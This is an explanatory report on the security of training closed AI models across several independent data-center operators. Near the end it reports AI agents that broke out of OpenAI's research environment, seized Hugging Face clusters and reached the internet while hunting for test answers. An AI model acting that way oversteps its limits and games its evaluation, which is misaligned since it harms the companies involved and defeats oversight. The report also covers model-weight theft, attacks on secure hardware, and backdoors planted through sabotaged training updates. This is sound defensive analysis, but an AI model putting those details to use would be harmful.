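# Training closed AI models across a consortium of vetted compute providers

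## Consortia of vetted compute providers and the model they would protect

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. This takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them secret, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models. Models with secret weights are called closed.

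Developers rent much of the hardware they train on. Data center operators own or lease the buildings and employ the people who have physical access to the machines. A consortium is a closed group of independent operators whose data centers train one model together. The developer vets each operator and admits it by agreement. Ordinary renting involves one operator per training run, but in a consortium several operators work on the same run, and each has machines that handle the secret model.

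How much of the model each provider handles depends on how the sites divide the work. In the usual method, data parallelism, every site loads a full copy of the model and trains it on a different portion of the data. The sites then exchange and combine the changes they have computed, and continue from the same new weights. This used to require extremely fast links. Newer algorithms let each site take many steps alone before synchronising, which reduces communication, often by a factor of up to 500, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). This makes training possible over long distances and ordinary connections, but every site still holds a full copy of the model.

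### Parties and locations

Kryś and colleagues sort training runs by two counts: how many parties contribute computing power, and in how many places it stands.

| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Grok 3 (xAI) | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
| Many parties | Hypothetical | INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect and contributors) |

The arrangement in the top right cell is now routine for large companies. Google trained its first Gemini models across several sites at once. According to the reference notes *Multicluster training*, each group of 4,096 Google chips held one replica of the model, and the groups synchronised within and between data centers. Google also kept redundant copies of the model in the machines so that it could restart quickly after a failure, and all the replicas and redundant copies stayed inside the company.

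INTELLECT-1, in the bottom right, came from the opposite tradition, in which contributors on different continents pool their chips over the internet. The most open of these networks let anyone join without permission. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 8.6 billion weights on one such network, using hardware from many owners. These networks are generally meant to produce models that the participants own in common, so confidentiality is hardly a concern.

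A consortium belongs in the same cell as INTELLECT-1 if we count only parties and places, but it is much closer to GPT-4.5 in other respects. Kryś and colleagues reserve the word "decentralised" for training without a central coordinating entity. In a consortium, the developer fills that role by deciding who joins, handing out the work and merging the results. Who controls admission is a third variable, and it matters more for security than the two on the grid. A developer can sign a contract with a known list of companies, inspect their buildings and ask about their staff, but it can't do any of this with anonymous volunteers.

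### Why a developer would want several operators

The most commonly cited reason for spreading a training run across sites is electricity. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, and they cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. That much power is hard to find in one place and easier to assemble across several regions. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, makes the same case and adds that spreading a run out reduces efficiency. Nobody outside the AI companies knows by how much, but the companies still seek giant single sites, which suggests that the loss is substantial.

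The need for power is a reason to train across many sites, but not to involve several operators, because a single large cloud company can provide many sites. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic signed an agreement with Amazon alone for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, which covers both training and serving its models.

Scarce computing power may be one reason to train across several providers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public treats access to computing power as a condition of the company's survival. Its main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its competitors, and Anthropic warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". A developer with four suppliers is less exposed to any one of them. But Anthropic also warns that these suppliers may learn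 things about its business that inform their own strategies, which complicates the design of a consortium. Developers also have few partners to choose from, and several of those build rival models. Researchers quoted by Transformer estimate that only around a dozen companies own data centers with enough computing power for frontier models.

Cost and national politics are a different motive for forming a consortium. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected a frontier training run to cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and the cluster it runs on to cost roughly ten times more. Few companies could pay for that alone, and few governments would want to. Allies who share the cost will expect access in return, and perhaps a data center in their own countries.

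### What exists today

Frontier AI developers already normally rent compute from several vendors. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, with Amazon as its primary training partner (Anthropic, 2026). It has since added capacity from SpaceX, and Forlini describes in-house software that assigns work to each provider's chips. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) lists a site with Oracle in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers among the machines on which OpenAI trains frontier models. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, markets a scheduler for training jobs that run across more than one cloud, though a sales page is weak evidence that anyone trains a frontier model that way.

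None of these companies has publicly described a single training run that spans independent operators, and no closed frontier model is publicly known to have been trained that way, though developers disclose little about where they train. OpenAI's account covers separate machines and separate jobs. Anthropic's software layer places workloads with different providers, but every training run could still stay inside one of them. Anthropic's description does imply that copies of Claude's weights already sit on hardware belonging to more than one company, at least when the models are in use, so trusting several operators with a closed model is current practice.

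The closest thing to a working consortium is an academic project. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained one language model on three public supercomputers up to 7,400 km apart: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States. Each site ran 100 training steps from a shared set of weights, then sent its changes to the weights to a coordinating server. The server averaged the changes in proportion to the amount of text each site had processed and returned new weights for the next round. Sites could drop out and rejoin. In one run of nearly 24 hours, sites left four times, and the system reassigned the unfinished data without losing or repeating any.

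The three-site model performed worse than one trained in a single place, scoring 34.7 against 28.2 on perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. Training across two sites took almost 20 hours, compared with under six at a single site. The model was also tiny, at 0.6 billion weights, and the training data were public. The experiment is good evidence that independent facilities with different chips and separate job queues can share a run. Palanciyan and colleagues had no reason to try to keep the resulting model secret, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether a consortium could do so.

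Some open networks have a closed stage. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* sets out a roadmap for Psyche, a network that coordinates training over the internet. The roadmap starts with a "permissioned testnet", a trial network for approved participants only, and moves towards open participation. Approval limits who may join but does not hide the model from participants, because each one downloads all of it before starting work. Nous Research also says that checking participants' contributions in practice is an open problem. A consortium that used this software would face both problems.

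Belfield sketches a partnership in which the United States, allied states and leading companies would build very large clusters and train frontier models on them. It would follow the F-35 fighter programme, which gives partner countries access to technology in tiers according to what they pay. Belfield concedes that the programme is notorious for running late and over budget. For security, Belfield ranks the partnership below a purely national project and above a corporate one. This ranking is a judgment based mainly on the idea that states can impose stricter controls on staff and sites than companies do. The plan would also consolidate training at one cluster, which places it in the grid's empty cell, with many parties and one location. The partners would not have to secure many sites, but they would give up the distributed power supply and national hosting that make a consortium attractive.

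### Copied weights and the attackers who want them

A developer cannot disable stolen weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card, because the file works without the developer's cooperation and the thief can copy it again. According to the American research organisation RAND (2024), the thief would otherwise need only chips to run the model and its architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which the thief may be able to infer from them. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model. It counts one certain leak and possibly a second among the leading models of their day, citing press reports on models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. A developer can sue whoever was responsible for a leak but cannot make the weights secret again.

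RAND's report also defines the scale that people in the field usually use to measure protection. It sorts attackers into five classes by "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. A system at one of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, can probably stop attackers of the corresponding class.

| Attackers | Who they are | Level that should stop them | Examples of what that level adds |
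|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | SL1 | Access controls, best-effort encryption of weights |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | SL2 | Guarded data centers, managed encryption keys, encryption in transit |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Insider-threat programme, software that restricts copying of weights |
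| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations, which the top states can mount more than 100 times a year | SL4 | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| OC5 | The handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states | SL5 | Complete isolation of stored weights from outside networks |

This scheme covers insiders, people with authorised access to a site, its machines or its management systems, only from SL3. RAND excludes them from the SL2 threat model but calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. This gap is severe for a consortium because each new operator brings more technicians whom the developer did not hire. A developer could bring every operator up to SL2, with guards at the door and keys properly managed, and still have no defence against a technician with a valid badge. In September 2024, Belfield wrote that no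 company met SL3.

RAND also wrote its measures for AI organisations to carry out themselves. In a consortium, the operator handles the guards, the searches for hidden devices and the monitoring of data-center staff, so a developer depends on other companies to reach SL3 or above. A high standard at most sites is not enough, because with data parallelism every operator has a copy of the weights, and RAND points out that additional, less secure copies let a thief get the weights even where security is otherwise comprehensive.

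The scale comes from interviews with about 30 experts, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was sufficient against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024. The levels also cover only theft. RAND set aside protection against someone altering the model, but an operator that takes part in training has opportunities to sabotage the model as well as copy it.

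### The cryptographic tools

Encryption in storage scrambles the weights on disk, so a stolen drive is useless without the key. Encryption in transit does the same for data moving between machines or sites. Both are mature, and RAND expects both by SL2. Neither protects data while a chip is processing it, because an ordinary chip needs unencrypted numbers to calculate.

Confidential computing, which first appears at SL4, uses hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated during processing so that the machine's operator cannot read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it as the next step for protecting weights, though RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not yet ready for production. Homomorphic encryption would go further by letting a chip compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but it requires far more computation. A developer that uses neither must trust the operator throughout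 the training run, because the weights are readable on the operator's machines.

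## What an operator can read or change during training, with and without hardware encryption

During a training run, the weights are nearly always in the memory of running machines, where encryption in storage and in transit does not protect them. What an operator can do with them depends on which part of the machine holds them and who controls that part.

### One training step at a rented site

An operator has several ways into a server. Technicians can open it, replace parts and plug in devices. Host administrators have full control ("root") of its operating system, or of the hypervisor, the software that divides one server into several virtual machines. The management controller, a small separate computer on the main board, lets the operator restart or reinstall the server remotely. The network card is often a computer too. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026),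 an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes Nvidia's BlueField card, which has its own processor cores, memory, Linux installation and management port. In Nvidia's reference design for AI clusters, this card carries the traffic in and out.

Training begins when the site loads a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer state. The optimizer state is a set of running averages used to compute the next change to each weight. A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need it. The server's main processor decrypts the checkpoint into ordinary memory and passes it to the accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculation. The accelerators use a batch of training data to compute how each weight should change, then combine their results over fast links inside the site. After many such steps, the site exchanges its accumulated change, called the update, with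 the other sites. It also saves a new checkpoint from time to time.

| Point in the step | State of the data | Who can read it | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint in storage | Encrypted | Anyone with the key | Storage administrators can delete it or substitute an older one |
| Server memory | Readable | Host administrators, anyone who takes over the host through its management controller, technicians with hardware on the memory | Largely the same people |
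| Accelerators and their links | Readable | Host administrators, technicians with a probe on a link | Host administrators, and technicians with more difficulty |
| Update to other sites | Encrypted once it leaves the server | Host administrators before encryption, or whoever controls the network card if the card does the encrypting | The same people |
| New checkpoint | Readable until the server encrypts it | Host administrators | Host administrators |

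An ordinary chip needs unencrypted numbers, so the server has to decrypt the weights before work starts, which leaves the decryption key in its memory. An administrator who can read that memory can take both the weights and the key, then use the key to decrypt stored checkpoints. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that on an unprotected machine, the hypervisor, the host operating system, another customer or a person with physical access could each read the weights. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) warns that an untrusted hypervisor can leak data moving between the processor and the accelerator.

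Low-communication training creates additional copies of the weights. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) explains that each machine also kept the weights in main memory, because the software calculates the update by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. A machine that joined partway through downloaded the full checkpoint from another participant, which took 30 to 60 minutes. In a consortium, one operator would therefore supply another's starting copy, and the developer would need its own record of what that copy should contain.

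Tampering is harder to detect during training than afterwards. A developer can check a finished model against a stored fingerprint, but weights in training change at every step, so there is no reference to check them against unless someone repeats the computation.

### Renting the whole machine

Developers already reduce this exposure without special hardware. Nanos and colleagues report that frontier labs rent bare-metal clusters, which are whole physical servers without a provider's hypervisor, and generally give the provider read-only access. The developer installs its own operating system and administers the host. No other customer shares the server, and the operator's staff have no routine login. RAND's SL3 measures also require machines that no other organisation uses.

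In the table's terms, bare metal is supposed to move the host administrator's powers from the operator to the developer, but this depends on the operator actually giving up its access. On one cluster that SemiAnalysis tested, a single key belonging to the provider gave root access to every host. The operator also keeps the management controller, because someone on site has to restart failed machines, and it may be able to use that controller to regain control of the host.

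In the default setting of Nvidia's BlueField network card, anyone with root on the server can reach the card's internal computer. A previous customer could therefore leave altered software on the card, where it would survive a wipe of the server's disks. Nvidia's "zero-trust" setting prevents this by locking the server out of the card's controls. This protects customers from one another, but the operator still controls the card. A developer that distrusts the operator has to encrypt its traffic before it reaches the card and restrict which parts of the server's memory the card can access.

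Bare metal is good protection against a careless provider or a hostile fellow customer, and it makes casual snooping by the operator's staff much harder. It does nothing about technicians. It is popular with frontier labs, which evidently consider it worth paying for, but Nanos and colleagues did not test it against an operator determined to steal a model.

### How quickly a copy could leave

Someone who has read the weights still has to get them out of the building. For illustration, a hypothetical model with a trillion weights at 2 bytes each would take up 2 terabytes (TB), or 16 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), a rate that large data centers handle easily, sending out a full copy would take about 27 minutes. At 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), it would take about 185 days.

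This is why RAND recommends at SL4 that hardware, such as a low-capacity cable, limit all data leaving the protected area each year to a small share of the weights' size, for example 5 percent. For the 2 TB model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second. RAND also warns that a thief may not need the full file. A copy that keeps only 4 bits of each weight still performs decently and would be a quarter of the size, so it could leave in about 46 days at 1 Mbit/s. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the full file. Some of its experts considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

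A tight bandwidth limit suits inference, the use of a finished model, because the output is mostly text. At six bytes per word, 1 Mbit/s carries about 20,000 words per second. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) builds on this difference between inference and training. Its design is for SL5 facilities that only run finished models, with fixed software, little connectivity and links that can physically carry data in only one direction.

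Training across sites needs far more outgoing capacity. INTELLECT-1's machines worked for about 38 minutes between exchanges. If each site in the illustration sent an uncompressed 2 TB update at that interval, it would need an average of 7 Gbit/s. The link would have to be faster than that because the machines wait during each exchange. Sending 2 TB in seven minutes, the longest exchange that Jaghouar and colleagues report, requires 38 Gbit/s.

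Compressing updates lowers the required rate, but a rate limit protects the model only if the compression is extreme. If an update is *c* times smaller than the weights and sites exchange updates every *T* minutes, a link just fast enough for the updates can carry a full copy of the model out in *c* × *T* minutes.

| Illustration: update sent every 38 minutes | Average rate needed | Time to send out 2 TB at that rate |
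|---|---|---|
| 4 TB (32 bits per weight) | 14 Gbit/s | 19 minutes |
| 2 TB (16 bits) | 7 Gbit/s | 38 minutes |
| 1 TB (8 bits) | 3.5 Gbit/s | 76 minutes |
| 20 GB (100 times smaller than the weights) | 70 Mbit/s | 2.6 days |
| 0.2 GB (10,000 times smaller) | 0.7 Mbit/s | 264 days |

INTELLECT-1 compressed its updates from 32 bits to 8. Jaghouar and colleagues report a 400-fold reduction in total traffic, but most of that came from exchanging updates less often, which the 38-minute interval already reflects. At that interval, an update would have to be about 280,000 times smaller than the weights to fit within RAND's example limit. Exchanging updates once a day would allow each one to be 38 times larger, but would probably make the model somewhat worse.

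The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) has the same conflict. It requires each set of machines that handles the weights to be in a single facility, puts a physical limit on outgoing data, and requires anything larger to go by courier on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across distant sites may be infeasible under these rules. They speculate about a form of training in which sites would exchange updates once a day on physical media.

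A consortium that trains over a network therefore gives up one of the few defences that still work after an attacker has got in. It can restrict where traffic goes, for example by letting each site connect only to the developer's server, and it can watch for more traffic than the expected update would produce. But an insider may be able to get around these software rules and monitoring.

### How confidential computing and attestation work

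Confidential computing prevents the host administrator from reading the data. The main processor creates a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The hypervisor and the host's operating system can start and stop this virtual machine but cannot read its memory. Nvidia's recent accelerators also support confidential computing. They encrypt their traffic with the processor and, in the Blackwell generation, with one another.

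None of this helps unless the developer can check, from far away, that the protection is switched on and that its own software is running inside. That is the job of attestation. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, describe how a company called Manifold Labs does this on machines owned by anonymous providers, which is a harder setting than a consortium:

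1. Manifold prepares a disk image with the necessary software and encrypts it with a new key. It calculates the fingerprint that the start-up software should produce, and stores the key and the fingerprint on a key server.
2. The provider downloads the image and starts it. The processor records a fingerprint of the firmware and system software that actually load.
3. The chip signs a report containing this fingerprint. The signature traces back to a key belonging to the manufacturer, Intel, whose online service checks it.
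4. If the signature is genuine and the fingerprints match, the key server releases the disk key in a form that only this virtual machine can use. Otherwise the disk stays encrypted.
5. About every 72 minutes the machine has to pass again. Each check includes a fresh random number, so that the provider cannot replay an old report, and a signed statement that the accelerators are genuine and in confidential mode.

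A developer in a consortium could run the key server itself and release the key to the weights only after a successful check, so an operator that altered the start-up software would get no key. This would change every row of the earlier table. The operator's administrators, management controllers and network cards would handle only encrypted data, and the new checkpoint would be encrypted before it left the confidential virtual machine. Patidar and colleagues, who work for Manifold and Intel, describe the design and its intended protections. Their paper is evidence that the mechanism can be built on independently owned machines, but it provides little evidence of how well the mechanism resists attack.

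The slowdown from hardware encryption has fallen but remains uncertain for large runs. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that each training step on four accelerators took on average 8.68 times as long with encryption on. The worst case, a version of the language model GPT-2, took 41.6 times as long, but sending data in larger batches reduced this to about three times. On a server with eight newer Blackwell chips, Asad and Grunseid measured a speed loss of 10 to 13 percent in the usual 16-bit format, although one 8-bit training job took 24 percent longer. The two studies used different models and ways of dividing the work, so chip improvements may explain only part of the gap.

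Asad and Grunseid tested only a single server, whereas a frontier site links thousands of accelerators across many servers. On the system they tested, confidential mode blocks the direct route between the network card and accelerator memory, so data must pass through the main processors at both ends. They did not measure how much this slows training. Exchanges between sites should slow down less, because they are infrequent and, in INTELLECT-1's design, already go through the main processor.

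Many accelerators do not support confidential computing. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a survey based on public documentation, found on-chip support only in Nvidia's products. A Google representative confirmed at an October 2025 workshop that the company's TPUs did not yet have it, and the survey found no equivalent memory encryption in Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic trains on both chips. A consortium that insisted on confidential computing could therefore lose some of the computing capacity that made using several operators attractive.

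### What hardware encryption leaves open

The developer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The manufacturer vouches for the key that signs each attestation report, and Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that the manufacturer also knows that key or the secret behind it. The manufacturer, or a thief who stole those secrets, could use them to make a fake machine look genuine. Secrets can also leak from the chips. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Attestation keys derive from that secret, so whoever holds it may be able to sign false reports.

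Side channels are another gap. Even when an attacker can't read the data, the timing of operations, the size of messages or the pattern of memory use may reveal something about it. Like Nvidia, Lee and colleagues leave such attacks out of their threat model. Nvidia does take some precautions, and Asad and Grunseid found that its confidential mode disables precise timers and profiling tools. Known weaknesses of the older H100 chips, according to elsiejang1, include readable control messages and revealing timing patterns. It is doubtful that anyone could recover a trillion weights this way, but a single encryption key is a more plausible target because it is much smaller.

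Physical access is the most serious problem for a consortium. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that let someone with access to a server's memory modules defeat the protection hardware encryption provides.

| Attack | Access required | Servers affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical access to the memory | Intel servers with older DDR4 memory | Recovered protected data |
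| Battering RAM | Physical access to the memory | Servers with DDR4 memory | Recovered protected data |
| TEE.fail | Physical access to the memory, plus control of the operating system's core | Intel and AMD servers with current DDR5 memory | Extracted signing keys and made false attestation possible |

TEE.fail matters most because it works on current servers. SecurityWeek reports that it also undermines Nvidia's accelerators, whose attestation relies on the main processor's protection. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers forged an attestation report with nonsensical contents that still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. In the scheme Patidar and colleagues describe, the key server uses such reports to determine whether to release a key.

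Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that these physical attacks are outside what the technology is meant to stop. AMD took the same view and planned no fix, according to The Hacker News (2025). Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is the threat these protections are supposed to address. The Hacker News also found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. A real fix requires new memory-encryption hardware, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for one.

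The risk from TEE.fail depends on who the attacker is. A remote hacker cannot physically reach the memory, but an operator's technician can. If the operator also administers the host, its staff have everything the attack requires. This is a reason to combine confidential computing with bare-metal renting, because if the developer runs the host's operating system, a dishonest technician also needs an accomplice or a way in through the management controller.

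Sakurai proposes a partial remedy for forged reports. An attacker could extract the keys from a machine at home and pass it off as one in a guarded data center. To prevent this, the organisation that runs the data center signs a certificate for the unique ID of each of its processors, and the remote party accepts only processors with a certificate. The check takes about five milliseconds. In a consortium, the developer could compile a list of approved processors when it admits an operator. But Sakurai assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the listed machines, so the scheme stops outsiders from impersonating an operator but does not protect against an operator that attacks its own machines.

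Confidential computing also suits training less well than inference. RAND sets three conditions for using it at SL4, which elsiejang1 summarises. The hardware must resist physical attack, the key to the weights must never leave the protected environment, and the only code allowed inside must be audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. RAND noted in 2024 that accelerators failed the first condition, and Thiergart and colleagues write in 2026 that commercial designs still don't cover physical attacks. Training can't meet the last condition as written, because it must output new weights and updates. A developer could encrypt these before they leave the protected environment, but it would have to audit much more complicated code, which researchers change often.

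### Sabotage by a member

An operator could also try to damage the model by altering the training data, the weights in memory or the update it sends. It could make the model perform worse or train in a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. Limits on outgoing data don't prevent this, because the damage is carried in an update the operator is already allowed to send.

If nobody checks the size of each site's update, a single site can move a plain average of the updates by any amount. The new weights in INTELLECT-1's method depend on such an average. With four sites, a quarter of any error that one site adds to its update reaches the shared model, and a saboteur can compensate by making the error four times larger. INTELLECT-1's compression clips extreme values, but it sets the limits from the spread of the values being sent, so an update that is too large throughout would pass.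 Weighting each site by the amount of text it has processed, as Palanciyan and colleagues did, would let a site gain influence by overstating its count if the server relied on the site's own figure.

The simplest defence is to compare updates and reject any that are unusually large or point in a very different direction from the rest. This catches crude sabotage and many hardware faults, but a careful saboteur could evade it by making a small change in every round that stays within the normal range. A strict filter would also discard some honest updates, which vary because each site trains on different data. With only three or four operators, the developer has few updates to compare when judging what is normal.

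A stronger check is for the developer to repeat randomly chosen rounds from the same weights and data, and compare its results with the operator's. Suppose the developer repeats 5 percent of a site's rounds and detects every corrupted round it repeats. A saboteur who corrupts 20 rounds would escape detection 36 percent of the time, and one who corrupts 60 would escape 5 percent of the time. The real odds would be worse for the developer, because different chips and software produce slightly different results from the same calculation, and a small change could be mistaken for that variation. The developer would also need trusted machines with 5 percent of the site's capacity.

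Open networks cannot vet their members, so they have looked for proofs that take less computation. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the machines that generated text for training also constructed a proof of that work, using the main processor while the accelerator kept running. The proof covers the generated text, but the trainer updated the weights separately. A consortium could therefore use this method to check members that only generate training material, but not to detect corrupted weight updates. No frontier model is publicly known to have been trained across independent operators, so there is no record of how often such checks would catch a deliberate saboteur at that scale.

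With attestation, the developer can verify that its own unaltered program produced an update inside a protected machine, so it has less need to judge whether the numbers look plausible. The program can also check a digital signature on the training data before using the data. For a consortium, this protection against tampering may be as valuable as secrecy, since it also prevents small changes that statistical filters would miss. But a member able to forge attestation reports could submit any update it wanted, so the physical attacks of 2025 weaken the defence against sabotage as well as theft.

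A developer that discovers sabotage can return to an earlier checkpoint and train again, which would not undo a theft. To do this, it needs regular checkpoints stored outside the operators' control, and it must know when the tampering began. If nobody notices a hidden behaviour until after release, the developer may have no checkpoint it can trust.

### The work left to guards and staff

At SL4, RAND adds confidential computing to everything it requires at SL1 to SL3, including the physical and personnel controls. At SL3 it requires at least two locked or guarded entrances between any public space and the machines, frequent searches for intruders, and routine searches for unauthorised devices, for example once a month. SL4 adds a separate room for the developer's hardware. With confidential computing in place, the device searches have the more specific purpose of finding anything attached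 to memory modules, internal links or management ports.

Someone also has to check that the hardware matches the records. Thiergart and colleagues propose that organisations test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that the host cannot read their memory and that they reject unsigned software. If the developer keeps a list of approved chips, staff have to match it to the machines in the racks and withdraw approval when a server leaves the site. Staff also need to reinstall the software on network cards between customers, because wiping the server does not wipe the cards.

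The developer's own employees must also review code carefully, because attestation confirms only that approved code is running, and approved code that sends out the weights would pass the check. RAND's SL3 therefore requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code. The key server needs the same care, because anyone who can change its list of accepted fingerprints can make it release the key to software they choose.

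Routine repairs are the hardest part to control. Memory modules fail in any large data center, and a technician who opens a server to replace one has the physical access that all three attacks of 2025 require. The draft SL5 standard would bar anyone from being alone in the areas that hold the weights, and would require an escort for anyone who had not passed its strictest vetting. In a consortium, the operator employs both the technician and the colleague watching them, unless the developer sends its own staff.

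## How risk grows with the number of operators

With data parallelism, each operator holds a copy of the model, so the weights stay secret only as long as every operator protects its copy. Each new operator adds another place where the weights can leak, even if it is as careful as the others.

### The basic formula

Suppose each site has the same chance, p, of losing the weights in a given year, and a breach at one site makes a breach at another neither more nor less likely. A single site stays safe for the year with probability 1 − p, and all n sites stay safe with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one theft is therefore:

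1 − (1 − p)^n

The figures below assume that p is 2 percent. They are an illustration, because nobody has published a measured value.

| Operators | Chance of a theft in one year | Chance of a theft in three years | Yearly risk per site that would keep the total at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 16.6% | 0.67% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 26.1% | 0.40% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 45.5% | 0.20% |

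While the total risk is small, it is roughly n times p, where n is the number of operators and p is the risk at each one. A developer that moves from one operator to five therefore needs each site to have about one-fifth the risk of the original to keep the total the same.

Risk also grows with the length of time each operator holds the weights. Five operators that hold them for three years create as much exposure, 15 site-years, as 15 operators that hold them for one. If the five kept the weights only for a three-month training run, the risk in the illustration would fall to 2.5 percent. Deleting the weights promptly therefore reduces risk with little effort, although the developer would struggle to confirm that no copy remained.

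The formula also assumes that each site attracts its own attempts at theft. But adding operators does not add attackers, and an attacker with the resources for only one serious operation a year would choose one site. Against that attacker, five equally safe sites are no worse than one. The danger from insiders does grow with the number of sites, because each site has its own staff. So does the danger from attackers who have the resources to target every site, as the leading states do. For five operators in the illustration, the true risk would be between 2 and 9.6 percent, probably nearer the top of that range.

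### Why the weakest operator can dominate

Real operators differ in risk. If their yearly risks are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one theft becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For example, four careful operators might each have a risk of 0.5 percent and a fifth a risk of 8 percent. The average is still 2 percent and the total hardly changes, at 9.8 percent, but most of it now comes from the fifth operator.

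This affects where money does the most good. Halving the risk at all four careful sites would lower the total from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, while halving it at the fifth site alone would lower it to 5.9 percent. Leaving out the fifth operator would lower it to 2 percent. An attacker who can tell which site is weakest will concentrate attempts there, which makes the imbalance worse. A developer that checks all its operators to the same depth, or judges them by their average, would miss how much of the risk comes from the weakest one.

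### Events that hit several operators at once

Breaches at different companies are not independent if the companies run the same software or buy from the same suppliers. A simple way to include this is to split p into two parts. Let β be the share of each site's risk that comes from events that hit every site together, with the rest arising separately at each site. The chance of at least one theft is then:

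1 − (1 − βp)(1 − (1 − β)p)^n

If p is 2 percent and β is one tenth, the risk with five replicas is 8.9 percent instead of 9.6 percent. The table extends this example to larger values of β.

| Share of risk from common causes (five operators) | At least one site breached in a year | All five breached in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | About 3 in a billion |
| One tenth | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| Half | 5.9% | 1% |
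| All | 2.0% | 2% |

Common causes reduce the risk of theft in this calculation because it holds each site's risk at 2 percent. One event that strikes all five sites therefore replaces five separate events, any of which would have been enough for a theft. In practice, joining a consortium may add a shared weakness to the risks each site already had. If all five operators installed a new management tool with a 1 percent yearly chance of exposing everything, the total risk would rise from 9.6 to 10.5 percent.

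The last column matters for any defence that relies on some sites staying honest when others fail, such as comparing updates to detect sabotage or splitting the model so that a thief needs parts from several sites. Even a small common cause makes a simultaneous failure hundreds of thousands of times more likely than it would be if sites failed independently.

Tests that Nanos and colleagues ran on 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026 provide evidence of real common causes. Most of these providers use Nvidia's drivers and container software, along with Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing jobs across many servers. On several providers' machines, the testers used a flaw that Nvidia had already fixed to break out of a container, the software enclosure around a customer's program. They gained full control of the virtual machine underneath and did not try to go further.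 Microsoft's Azure, one of the better-rated providers, was also running an Nvidia driver older than the recommended minimum.

Frontier labs rent whole servers, so a flaw that lets one customer reach another matters less to them. But a flaw in a driver or in the software that manages the cluster could still affect every site that uses it. RAND notes that states reuse the attack tools they develop, so each further attack costs much less than the first. An attack that works on one operator's management system may need little change to work on a similar system at another operator.

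Sites that use the same chips can fail together, and better administration cannot remove that risk. If the developer's key server accepts a forged attestation report from one site, the same forgery could work at every site with the same processors. Using different chips at different sites would make it less likely that all of them fail together, but it would not prevent a first theft, because a flaw in any one type of chip would expose a full replica of the model.

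The developer is itself a common cause, because its software runs at every site and its staff hold credentials for all of them. A security incident at one company can also spread to another, as happened in July 2026. Nanos and colleagues recount how AI agents in OpenAI's research environment took over a server that supplies software packages, reached the internet and gained administrator control of several clusters at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the answers to a test. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but OpenAI did not know its full extent until the two companies worked together. Consortium members would have more connections than those two companies did, which is a reason to agree on joint incident response before training starts.

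### People, links and suppliers

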